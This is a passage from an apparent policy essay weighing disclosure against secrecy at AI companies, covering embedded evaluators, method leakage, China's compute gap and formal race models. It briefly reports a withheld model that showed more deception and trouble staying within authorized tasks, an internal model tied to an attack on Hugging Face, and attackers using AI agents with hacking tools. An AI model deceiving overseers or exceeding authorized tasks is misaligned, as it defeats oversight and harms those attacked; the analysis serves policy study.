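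The company would also take a risk by ending the arrangement. Anthropic publicly promised ongoing access, and a company that expelled METR would raise suspicion that METR had found something. That risk is smaller with a six-week pilot, because a company that disliked the result could simply not arrange another.

### Deeper access without publication

Supporters of selective access can answer many of these complaints by pointing to how fast the terms have changed. In 2025 METR read documents that Anthropic had chosen for it. By March 2026 it had a researcher inside the company for three weeks, and by October it had six people there with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI says its assessors can see source code, training data, model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Neither company had to publish its methods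 to provide this access.

The new arrangements also address part of the Planned Obsolescence complaint. In its work at OpenAI, METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, read records of what the model did, and change its line of inquiry as it learns more, so it will no longer have to guess every relevant question before seeing any evidence. The evaluator who made the complaint is especially keen on embedded assessments and thinks auditing can achieve a lot, but she believes anything less than total research transparency will make AI systems harder to trust.

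Companies could give examiners deeper access or add more examiners, but adding examiners won't catch faults that leave traces only in records no examiner may see. Suppose 40% of serious faults are of this kind, and each examiner has an even chance of catching any of the others. One examiner would catch 30% of all serious faults, three working independently would catch about 53%, and no number of examiners could catch more than 60%. If they could see everything, three would catch about 88%. These figures are invented, but they show why adding a fourth organisation with the same restrictions may help less than letting one of the first three read the company's Slack messages.

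Real examiners are also less independent than those in the example. A few nonprofits do most of this work, and their staff tend to have similar ideas about what could go wrong. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second group that repeats a test may catch the first group's mistakes, but it can do so only if the company admits it too.

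Examiners given deeper access could leak a company's methods or have them stolen, and a small nonprofit may be easier to steal from than the company. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. Companies can reduce this risk by making examiners work on site and on company equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, though this also gives the company more control over the examiners' work.

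The public cannot check the examiners' work, however much access the examiners have. This matters most for questions on which experts disagree. If METR reports that a training run contained no sign of deception, outsiders can decide whether to believe its search was thorough, but they cannot look for a sign that METR would not have recognized. Apollo Research's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work helps, because readers can at least see which questions it could not answer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

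### When a company catches the problem itself

Companies would need examiners less if they reliably caught their own mistakes. The best recent evidence that they sometimes catch them is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

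OpenAI had also slowed down in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some work after finding that an upcoming model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to continue too. Bostrom worries that insiders will fool themselves about safety, but that did not happen here, or at least it did not last long enough for the model to be released.

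The August pause is weaker evidence than the September decision because it followed a public failure. OpenAI said it stopped certain training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger training runs until 28 August. These precautions were sensible, but insiders took them only after their systems had harmed someone else. With GPT-6.1 Astra, they seem to have acted before the model reached any customers.

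Outsiders could verify very little about that second decision. They knew that OpenAI had announced it, that the model did not appear, and that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, but they could not see the test results or the standard the model had missed. If OpenAI wrote the standard before running the tests, the decision is good evidence that its safety process can overrule its commercial plans. If managers set it after seeing the results, they might decide differently next time if a competitor is further ahead.

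Outsiders also could not tell whether staff kept using the model. Withholding a deceptive model from customers does little to reduce the dangers of using it internally, where it might have access to the company's code and help train its successor. An examiner with employee-like access could check for continued use in an afternoon by looking at usage records.

The November agreements may not help much in this case. Transluce could not publish results about GPT-6.1 Astra while it remained internal-only. Apollo Research has wider scope, because its work covers internal use and OpenAI has promised it some unreleased models, but OpenAI chooses which ones. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which might or might not be the one that produced GPT-6.1 Astra.

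An examiner who wanted to know how good OpenAI's tests are might learn more from GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, because it passed. Unlike a failure, a mistaken pass gives the company no reason to investigate. Transluce is due to spend its six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can publish its findings about models OpenAI has released.

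## Whether secrecy keeps methods from rivals and attackers

The main drawback of disclosure is proliferation. Information that lets outsiders check a company's safety claims may also help hostile or careless people build or misuse AI. How much it helps them depends on what they would have learned anyway, and on whether they have the chips, data and skills to use it.

### What a recipient can do with it

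Someone who obtains a model's weights can use it at once, with far fewer computers than the developer needed to train it, while someone who obtains only the methods still has to build a model. Some methods are also hard to pass on. The AI Futures Project points out that new architectures spread easily, as do better optimization algorithms, which adjust the weights during training. But a company may have improved its models by building a huge collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and a rival that reads about the collection still has to build its own. Small laboratories also gain little from techniques that a company has fitted to its own hardware or that work only in enormous training runs.

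A capability report shows that something is possible. This helps a rival decide where to spend its money, and occasionally it gives someone a new idea for doing harm. Al-Qaeda, for instance, started exploring biological weapons after learning that the American government was worried about them, though this didn't teach it how to make them.

A safety case is even less useful to someone building a model, but it becomes more sensitive if it describes safeguards in enough detail for an attacker to get around them.

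Selling access to a model also lets rivals copy some of its abilities. A rival can collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which researchers call distillation. This doesn't require the original model's weights or methods, so it can help competitors catch up even if the company publishes nothing.

### How methods leak

Methods are harder to keep secret than a leading model's weights, because the weights fill an enormous file, while an employee can remember a good idea and take it to a new job. Anthropic's founders, for example, already knew a good deal about training large language models when they left OpenAI.

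For Plan A, the AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under total research transparency. It guesses that about 47% would leak under filtered transparency, which lets researchers go home, and 14% under algorithmic security, which confines them to the site.

These are very rough guesses from people who say they are not security experts and would like those who are to make their own forecasts. The guesses depend on how much progress comes from ideas that are easy to describe, such as architectures, and how much from better datasets. The guesses also leave out how quickly methods would leak, which is a serious gap. A method that takes two years to leak helps a rival much less than one it can read the same week, so publication could help rivals more than the percentages suggest.

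If the guesses are right, publishing methods instead of filtering them would give other projects another 20 percentage points of the leader's progress, or about one extra year in every five. Confining the researchers would reduce what other projects gain by 33 points, or about one year in every three. The strictest option therefore gets more of its protection from controlling people than from withholding papers.

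No leading AI company confines its staff, so methods probably already leak a lot under ordinary corporate secrecy. They may leak less than they would under filtered transparency, which also lets American and Chinese auditors into the site. But perfect secrecy is the wrong baseline for judging publication, because companies don't have it.

### The Manhattan Project

In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo compares AI secrecy with the Manhattan Project. He says that the project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

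In 1944 the War Department told a few congressional leaders about the atomic bomb so that they would approve its funding, but most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists copied the design for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

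Stolen information about the American atomic bomb saved the Soviet Union some time, but Soviet scientists would have succeeded without it. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 with no intelligence about the American one. Even with the design, they had to find uranium and build reactors, much as someone with stolen AI methods still needs chips.

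Holloway's estimate can also be used against Kokotajlo. If the theft saved the Soviet Union two or three years, better security would have extended the American lead by that much, which is longer than the six months Bostrom's imagined developer needed to install its safety controls. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can hide a project from its own legislature and still fail to stop foreign spies, but it does not show that stopping them would have been pointless.

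### Whether secrecy harms the people who keep it

Some defenders of openness think secrecy weakens a country even if its secrets never leak. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued this in "The Weapon of Openness" (1989), an essay about technological competition between countries. He used "openness" to mean "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions".

Kantrowitz thought secret projects made worse technical decisions because outside experts could not point out mistakes. If two groups inside a project disagreed, neither could call on the wider scientific community for support, so the more influential group would tend to win. Managers could also hide waste and avoid changes of course that would embarrass them. People would get used to this and carry the habits into the next secret project. He expected a country that relied on secrecy to gain at first but eventually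 fall behind a more open one.

He made an exception for emergencies. An organisation that has just become secretive still has the habits it learned when it was open, and its staff may be too committed to the common goal to abuse the secrecy. This would explain how the Manhattan Project could be both secretive and very successful.

A sympathetic reviewer noted that Kantrowitz gave few examples and even fewer sources, and wondered why private companies, which usually develop products in secret, do not decay as he described. A more sceptical reader pointed out that the National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. The reader also saw no obvious decline between the 1950s and the 1980s in the work of organisations such as the NSA and the American military research agency DARPA, which had worked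 in secret for decades. This is hard to test properly because larger budgets could have hidden any damage.

The two agreed that secrecy does harm, but not that the harm keeps growing. If the harm to an organisation builds slowly, an AI company that keeps its methods secret only for the last year or two before transformative AI might avoid most of it. Kantrowitz's exception for emergencies then supports secrecy in that period. But his point about outside experts applies from the first day of secrecy, and a secret project that is about to trust a powerful system may not have time to recover from a bad decision.

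### How far behind rivals are

American companies keep most of their methods secret, but their lead over Chinese companies is short. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to *AI*, a newsletter article by Parekh (2026) that draws on reporting by The Information. That estimate is second-hand, but 1a3orn's estimate of eight months is not very different.

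Chinese companies used American technology mainly by training on smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and distilling American models. None of these required an American company's methods, so the short lag between American and Chinese models is not evidence that methods are leaking. They may be leaking anyway, and Chinese researchers may also have found similar methods themselves.

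Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI started policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. The DeepSeek researchers thought the American lead could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. By their estimate, stopping it would add three to six months to the lead without American companies hiding any more of their methods.

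Method secrecy has not given American companies the lead of a year or two that advocates of tighter security hoped for in 2024, though their lead might have been even shorter if they had published everything.

The lag also affects which models attackers can get, because Chinese companies release the weights of some of their strongest models. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 as the latest in a run of striking open-weight releases. An attacker can therefore download a capable model whether or not American companies publish their methods.

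### Chips as a barrier

Methods are most useful to people with enough computing power to apply them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were there.

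Their best estimate is that the Horinger site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, or about eight times as much if the true figure for Horinger is at the top of the range.

One site can't represent a whole country, but Huawei is also far behind in total production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips will provide roughly 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips quickly enough to keep them busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

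China is less short of buildings and electricity. Everlyn and colleagues put its data centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. These figures include data centres that do ordinary computing, so they don't show that China has nearly half as much capacity for AI as the United States.

Comparing sites inside China also misses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way, and Parekh reports that the foreign data centres were vital to training Kimi K3. American rules banned the sale of the best chips to China, but Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rules did not stop Chinese companies from using those chips over the internet.

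A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence if they use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Existing sites have 90 days to get one. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, but other companies may try to rent through intermediaries.

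If the rule works, Chinese companies will have more reason to want American methods, since a more efficient method can partly make up for missing chips, but they will be less able to use methods that need very large training runs. Publishing a technique that halves the cost of training would help them a great deal, while one that improves only the very largest models might hardly help them.

### What attackers use today

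Most criminals have no prospect of training a leading model, and recent attacks suggest that they don't need to. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sold unauthorized access to companies' models through APIs, the connections that programs use to send requests to a model.

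Security specialists originally wrote the hacking software to test their own defences. The most prominent example is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. Such programs let an AI agent search a network for weaknesses quickly and cheaply, and try something else when an attempt fails. The agency said none of the weaknesses were new and ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly everything it saw.

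This evidence concerns access to models more than published methods. The attackers needed a running model and software to direct it, and a paper explaining how OpenAI trained its latest model would not have given them either. But the attacks are a reason to keep weights secure, check who buys access, and monitor what customers do.

Published methods could still help attackers indirectly. If a company used them to train a better model and released the weights, attackers could download that model. Total research transparency would address this by banning new advanced open-weight models, but a company that published its methods today would be doing so without such a ban.

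### Which disclosures are most dangerous

The sceptical reader of Kantrowitz proposed judging disclosures by whether they help good people more than bad ones. If dangerous people already know something or cannot use it, a company can publish it with little harm. Otherwise the company might share it only with people it trusts. The table applies this test to the evidence above, comparing recipients that already have large data centres with those that do not.

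| What a developer discloses | Danger from rival companies and states | Danger from criminals and small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high: they can use the model and train it further | Very high: they can use it without safeguards |
| Methods for training large models | High, unless they already have equivalent methods | Low while training needs many chips |
| Cheap methods for improving finished models | Moderate: they could probably develop their own | High: they can apply them to open-weight models |
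| Access to a running model | Moderate: they can distil it | High if the company does not monitor use |
| Capability reports | Low: they learn what is possible | Usually low, but higher if a report suggests a new way to do harm |
| Safety cases | Low without details of methods | Low without details of safeguards |

These ratings are judgements, and some recipients do not fit neatly into either column. For instance, a state could give a model to a criminal group. But the table shows why proliferation is a weak objection to much of what Kokotajlo first proposed. Internal test results and safety cases would do little to help rivals build a model. His proposal to let 10,000 researchers use internal models is riskier, because a rival could distil the models through a researcher's account.

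Proliferation is a much stronger objection to publishing methods than to sharing them with selected examiners, which avoids most of the danger if the examiners keep the methods secret. The danger comes mainly from what companies and states with large data centres could do with the methods. The case for publishing anyway depends partly on how much these rivals have already stolen or discovered, which outsiders cannot measure well.

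### If less computing power is enough

Chips will be a weaker barrier if better methods keep reducing the number a developer needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that, as methods improve, the computing power needed for the same performance falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year. The estimate comes from comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share the same basic methods, so the comparison helps separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods.

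Combining this rate with the AI Futures Project's guesses gives a rough idea of what secrecy could achieve. Suppose a project never gets more chips and relies entirely on methods that leak from the leader. The table shows how long that project would take to match a model the leader trains today. The middle column uses the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2.

| Share of progress that leaks | With 1/14 of the leader's computing power | With 1/1,000 |
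|---|---|---|
| 67% (total research transparency) | 3.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 47% (filtered transparency) | 4.5 years | 12 years |
| 14% (algorithmic security) | 15 years | 39 years |

Real Chinese companies are only months behind because they also make discoveries, rent chips and distil American models. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the policies than for predicting dates. Publishing instead of filtering would save the larger project about 1.4 years and the smaller one about 3.5 years. Confining researchers would delay both for much longer, but only if the company could limit leaks to 14%.

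The leader would have a better model by the time the others caught up with today's. That is somewhat reassuring if the worry is a race, but less so if today's model can already help someone make a biological weapon, because it would still be dangerous then. The world may, however, have used the delay to improve its defences.

Progress may also be faster than 3.5-fold a year. One analysis of benchmark scores implied that the cost of matching an older model falls 16- to 26-fold a year. This probably overstates how fast methods improve, because newer models' training often includes more of the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. But at 16-fold a year, the smallest project in the table would need only 3.7 years under total research transparency.

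One reader of Plan A feared a sudden breakthrough, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that once researchers have developed a fundamentally different kind of learning algorithm, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligent system from scratch. Others doubt that a small project could do this. Another reader of Plan A estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power, which would leave few important methods for someone with modest hardware to use.

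If Byrnes is right, criminals and small groups could use training methods that are now of little use to them, and publishing such a method would be nearly as dangerous as publishing weights. The method might also be unusually hard to keep secret, since people could remember the idea and test it without a large data centre. A company that discovered one should not publish it, but could not count on secrecy for long, so it would have to warn governments quickly, while few other people knew how it worked.

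## Whether disclosure speeds or slows the race

Disclosure could also change how fast the leading companies move and how much danger they accept. Bostrom expects published methods to bring rivals so close together that none will risk pausing for safety work. Kokotajlo thinks rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever anyone announces. His AI Futures Project expects full publication to slow them down, because no company could keep the profit from a discovery. Nobody has tested these predictions on real AI companies. Most of the argument rests on mathematical models, whose results differ because of their assumptions about what companies can see and whether they can stop.

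### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. It has four main ingredients:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
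- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins, and the winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much each team loses if another one succeeds. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

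Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.2. The rival would do so because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds, whereas winning gives it a nearly 20% chance of success. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.4. The rival could then overtake only by giving up all its precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

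More generally, let Δ be the size of the lead. A rival gets just under *s* − Δ if it overtakes and *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, for example, safety is 0.5. The rival could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, but it gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing.

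Armstrong and colleagues treat the lead as fixed, but their formula can show what might happen if publishing methods halved the lead and a credible promise to share AI's benefits lowered enmity.

| Invented case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret methods, no sharing of benefits | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Published methods, no sharing of benefits | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
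| Published methods, shared benefits | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Secret methods, shared benefits | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, publishing methods alone makes a disaster more likely. Publishing them and sharing the benefits is better than doing neither, but the safest course is to share the benefits and keep the methods secret. Publication therefore helps only if it reduces enmity between rivals by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues think publication might reduce enmity. They list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust, and note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

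*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a more direct way of reducing enmity, in which companies commit in advance to share exceptional profits from AI. Bostrom pointed out that rivals would trust such a promise only if the winner could not withdraw it.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The best-known result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns information about capability, not methods. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. With two teams, enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give disaster risks of 0%, 33% and 42%.

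A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether the race is close. In this example, cutting safety is too unlikely to change who wins to justify the danger, so both teams stay fully safe. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to compensate, though a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When everyone's capability is public, even two very strong teams cut corners if their capabilities are close.

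The safest of these situations is not a policy option, because companies know a good deal about their own models. The practical choice is between private and public information, and either can be safer. If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. Disclosure helps here because without it many weak teams would cut corners needlessly, and because it is easier to stay ahead of less hostile rivals.

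The number of teams also matters. In the first example, with public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%, because a rival is more likely to be close behind the leader.

The model leaves out much of what companies could do in a real race. Teams choose their level of safety once, cannot slow down later or make agreements, and never find that safety work improves the product. Every team dislikes every other team equally. The most important omission may be luck, because in the model the team with the highest score always wins.

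In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a model of a race between two states. A number, *m*, sets how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. They find that public information is less dangerous than private information unless a small advantage is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small cut in safety is very likely to bring victory.

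Disclosure could slow a race by showing that a rival is behind, and the atomic bomb is a possible example. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about the German project might have slowed the American one, or at least reduced its early support.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. This weakens the case for disclosure if companies reach transformative AI by making today's models larger. If they need a fundamentally new idea, luck will matter more and publishing capabilities looks safer.

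Whether a larger lead is safer can depend on how hostile the two sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which a moderately hostile state that is behind leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, so helping it catch up would be dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a wider gap increases the risk when the two sides are very hostile.

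### Stopping when a rival might not

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in this position. Both improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either continues, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Beyond a certain point, each would rather stop than continue, provided the other stops too.

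Both companies stop by that point in every equilibrium if each sees immediately when the other stops. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans in which neither company could do better by changing only its own. A company left racing by itself would rather stop than keep running the risk, so the first to stop can count on the other to follow.

Fudenberg and Koh then make two changes. Each company learns that the other has stopped only after a delay of uncertain length, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Trust is the odds that the rival is rational. The results fall into three ranges:

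- With low trust, neither company ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With intermediate trust, there are two equilibria. Rational companies may both stop at once, or both may race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
- With high trust, it becomes worthwhile to stop first. Two rational companies could still race forever, but the probability is at most the square of the high-trust threshold divided by the actual odds. If the odds are three times the threshold, it is at most one in nine.

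If time is measured in years and the average delay is two years, the paper's formulas and illustrative figures imply that trust is low when each company gives the other less than about a 9% chance of being rational, and high when that chance is above about 17%. When it is 50%, two rational companies have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever.

These thresholds are low because the example assumes a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. If that chance were 45%, no equilibrium would avoid disaster unless each company thought the other at least 38% likely to be rational. Companies that consider the danger smaller need to trust each other more. Publishing evidence of danger might therefore help them stop racing, even if it revealed nothing about how fast any company was moving.

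Faster detection that a rival has stopped can at first make stopping less likely. Suppose each company gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, both might agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof would mean years of danger. When the delay is shorter, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about seven months, because a company that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow soon.

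Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, and concludes that a slowdown would need both trust and ways to verify what companies report, much as nuclear arms control did. This seems right, but it supports a fairly narrow kind of disclosure. A company needs to know whether its rival has stopped, and computing records or an inspector could show this without revealing the rival's training methods.

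Fudenberg and Koh also note that their result changes if the danger remains after everyone stops, for instance because dangerous models are still in use. Companies would then stop only if continuing made the danger grow quickly. If the danger was already high and rising slowly, they would keep going because they would have little left to protect.

### Slowing down while the best models stay hidden

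Real companies have options between racing and stopping forever. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this version of the problem. Two companies each choose a development speed, from zero to a maximum, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger as long as the best model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the danger may grow as the model gets further ahead of safety research.

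If the danger is low, companies always race. If it is high enough, both can keep to the safe speed without a treaty, because a disaster would cost each of them its future profits. If the danger is in between, they may race, or they may keep to the safe speed because any cheating would set off a race.

The threat of a rival's response is weaker when companies hide their best models. A company that starts racing in secret builds a lead until it releases its model, and its rival then responds too late to take the lead away. In the middle range of danger, neither company will keep to the safe speed if the delay before release exceeds a certain length.

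The longest workable delay can be very sensitive to the level of danger. With one set of the paper's profit figures, and with danger constant beyond the safe point, reducing the danger by a third shortens it by about 86%. Companies that think the danger is moderate would have to show each other their internal progress almost immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore think companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through embedded evaluators such as METR. This is a direct argument for disclosing more as AI nears transformative capability, when more of the important progress happens inside companies. Like the case for disclosure in *Racing to Ruin*, it applies to capabilities, and publishing methods could even undermine the commitment by giving a cheater more to work with. The companies also have to want to slow down. If they do not believe in the danger,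 they may only use the same information to decide how hard to race.

### When nobody can keep a new method

The AI Futures Project makes a different argument for publishing methods, which is that it would weaken companies' strong incentive to look for new ones. A company's lead comes largely from methods its competitors lack. Under total research transparency, competitors would see each new method almost at once, so the discoverer would gain little by being first.

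Its example is research on models whose reasoning people cannot read. Such models would pass long strings of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing their reasoning down. This might be more efficient, but many researchers think losing the written reasoning would be a shame. The four companies that METR assessed early in 2026 said they did not use such designs, but each has reason to investigate them in case a competitor develops them first.

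The AI Futures Project argues that if all research were public, a company could forgo designs that prevent it from monitoring its models, knowing that it would see any serious attempt by a rival to develop one. It would also have little reason to pursue such a design itself, since it would give up monitoring for an advantage that every rival would share. Government audits alone would not have this effect, because the company could still keep the advantage to itself and would have an incentive to persuade the auditors that the design was less dangerous than it sounded.

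Suppose such a design costs $1 billion to develop and earns its owner an extra $3 billion a year until rivals copy it. If they take a year, the company makes $2 billion. If they take six months, it still makes $500 million. The research is unprofitable only if they copy it within four months. In this invented example, ordinary leaks may do little to discourage dangerous research, while immediate publication could discourage it a great deal.

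Publication would not remove every reward, though. A company with far more chips than its rivals could make better use of a published method. It could also gain from cheaper computing, even if its rivals' costs fell too, unless competition forced it to pass all the savings on to customers. Companies would still compete over training data, much of which the plan would keep private. But publication would remove the commercial advantage of a safety technique that makes a product more reliable, just as it would for a dangerous technique.

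The example about unreadable reasoning is persuasive mainly because each company would prefer that nobody develop the technique. When that is true of a technique, companies benefit just from seeing that their rivals are holding back. An examiner who could read the companies' code could give them this assurance without publication, but they would still be tempted to cheat first.

### Letting rivals use internal models

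A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would require a company to let researchers at competing companies use a model once the company's own staff were using it. The company would keep the weights on its own computers and would not have to explain how it had trained the model.

The proposal is meant to make automating AI research less profitable. Suppose Google DeepMind has the better model for science, while Anthropic has the better one for coding. Anthropic can use its coding model to speed up its research and build a science model that beats DeepMind's. If DeepMind can use the coding model too, Anthropic loses that advantage. DeepMind might even win by spending on better scientific data while Anthropic pays to develop the coding model. Each company would then be tempted to let others pay to automate AI research, and all of them would invest less in it.

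Companies value each other's tools. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of GPT-5's launch.

Internal model transparency would also let rivals' safety teams test models that the public has not seen. For example, OpenAI's competitors might have noticed problems with the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack, and they would have had good reason to report them. The United States could begin by applying the policy to its own companies. If China joined later, each country would mainly have to check that the other's companies were serving the same models that those companies' researchers used, which would be much easier than monitoring every datacentre.

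The proposal's author acknowledges several unsolved problems. Someone would have to decide which companies qualify. A company might serve its rivals a weakened version of its model or charge them an absurd price. Coding models also earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so companies would still want to build them. In the short term, AI would probably advance faster because companies that had fallen behind could compete again.

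Rivals could also distil the model and so keep some of its abilities permanently. They would also have to send questions about their own research to a competitor's computers, so they might not dare to use the model for their most important work. Strong privacy rules would reassure them but make it harder to catch anyone copying the model.

### Would all the American companies speed up?

Internal model transparency might speed up the race in the short term, and most kinds of disclosure carry the same danger among American companies. These companies probably spy on one another less than China spies on them, so they have more to learn than China does from what their competitors publish.

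How much publication would speed up AI companies depends on how far their discoveries overlap. Suppose three equal companies each find improvements that make training 1.5 times as efficient every year. Sharing changes nothing if they all find the same improvements, but if they find completely different ones whose gains multiply, sharing all of them makes each company's training about 3.4 times as efficient every year.

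Publication might also make companies do less research, as the AI Futures Project expects. In the first case, any reduction would slow the whole field, but in the second, each company's own progress would have to fall by about two-thirds just to return the field to its original pace. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their secret methods overlap, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

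Disclosure could speed up the field without making it less careful. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2025 essay suggested asking whether companies would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. If they would not, disclosure could do more good by bringing in governments and outside researchers.

Another participant thought it would be better for reckless companies to reveal their methods to careful ones than the reverse. But a careful company may guard its secrets better, so it could lose the most from a rule that made everyone publish.

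Publishing methods could also bring more companies into the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry devotes more to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Publication would have this effect only if newcomers could also get enough chips to compete.

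A leader could share its methods in exchange for a concession from a rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader gives a rival some of its discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. A leader that has already published all its methods can't offer them in such a bargain.

### Evidence that would separate the predictions

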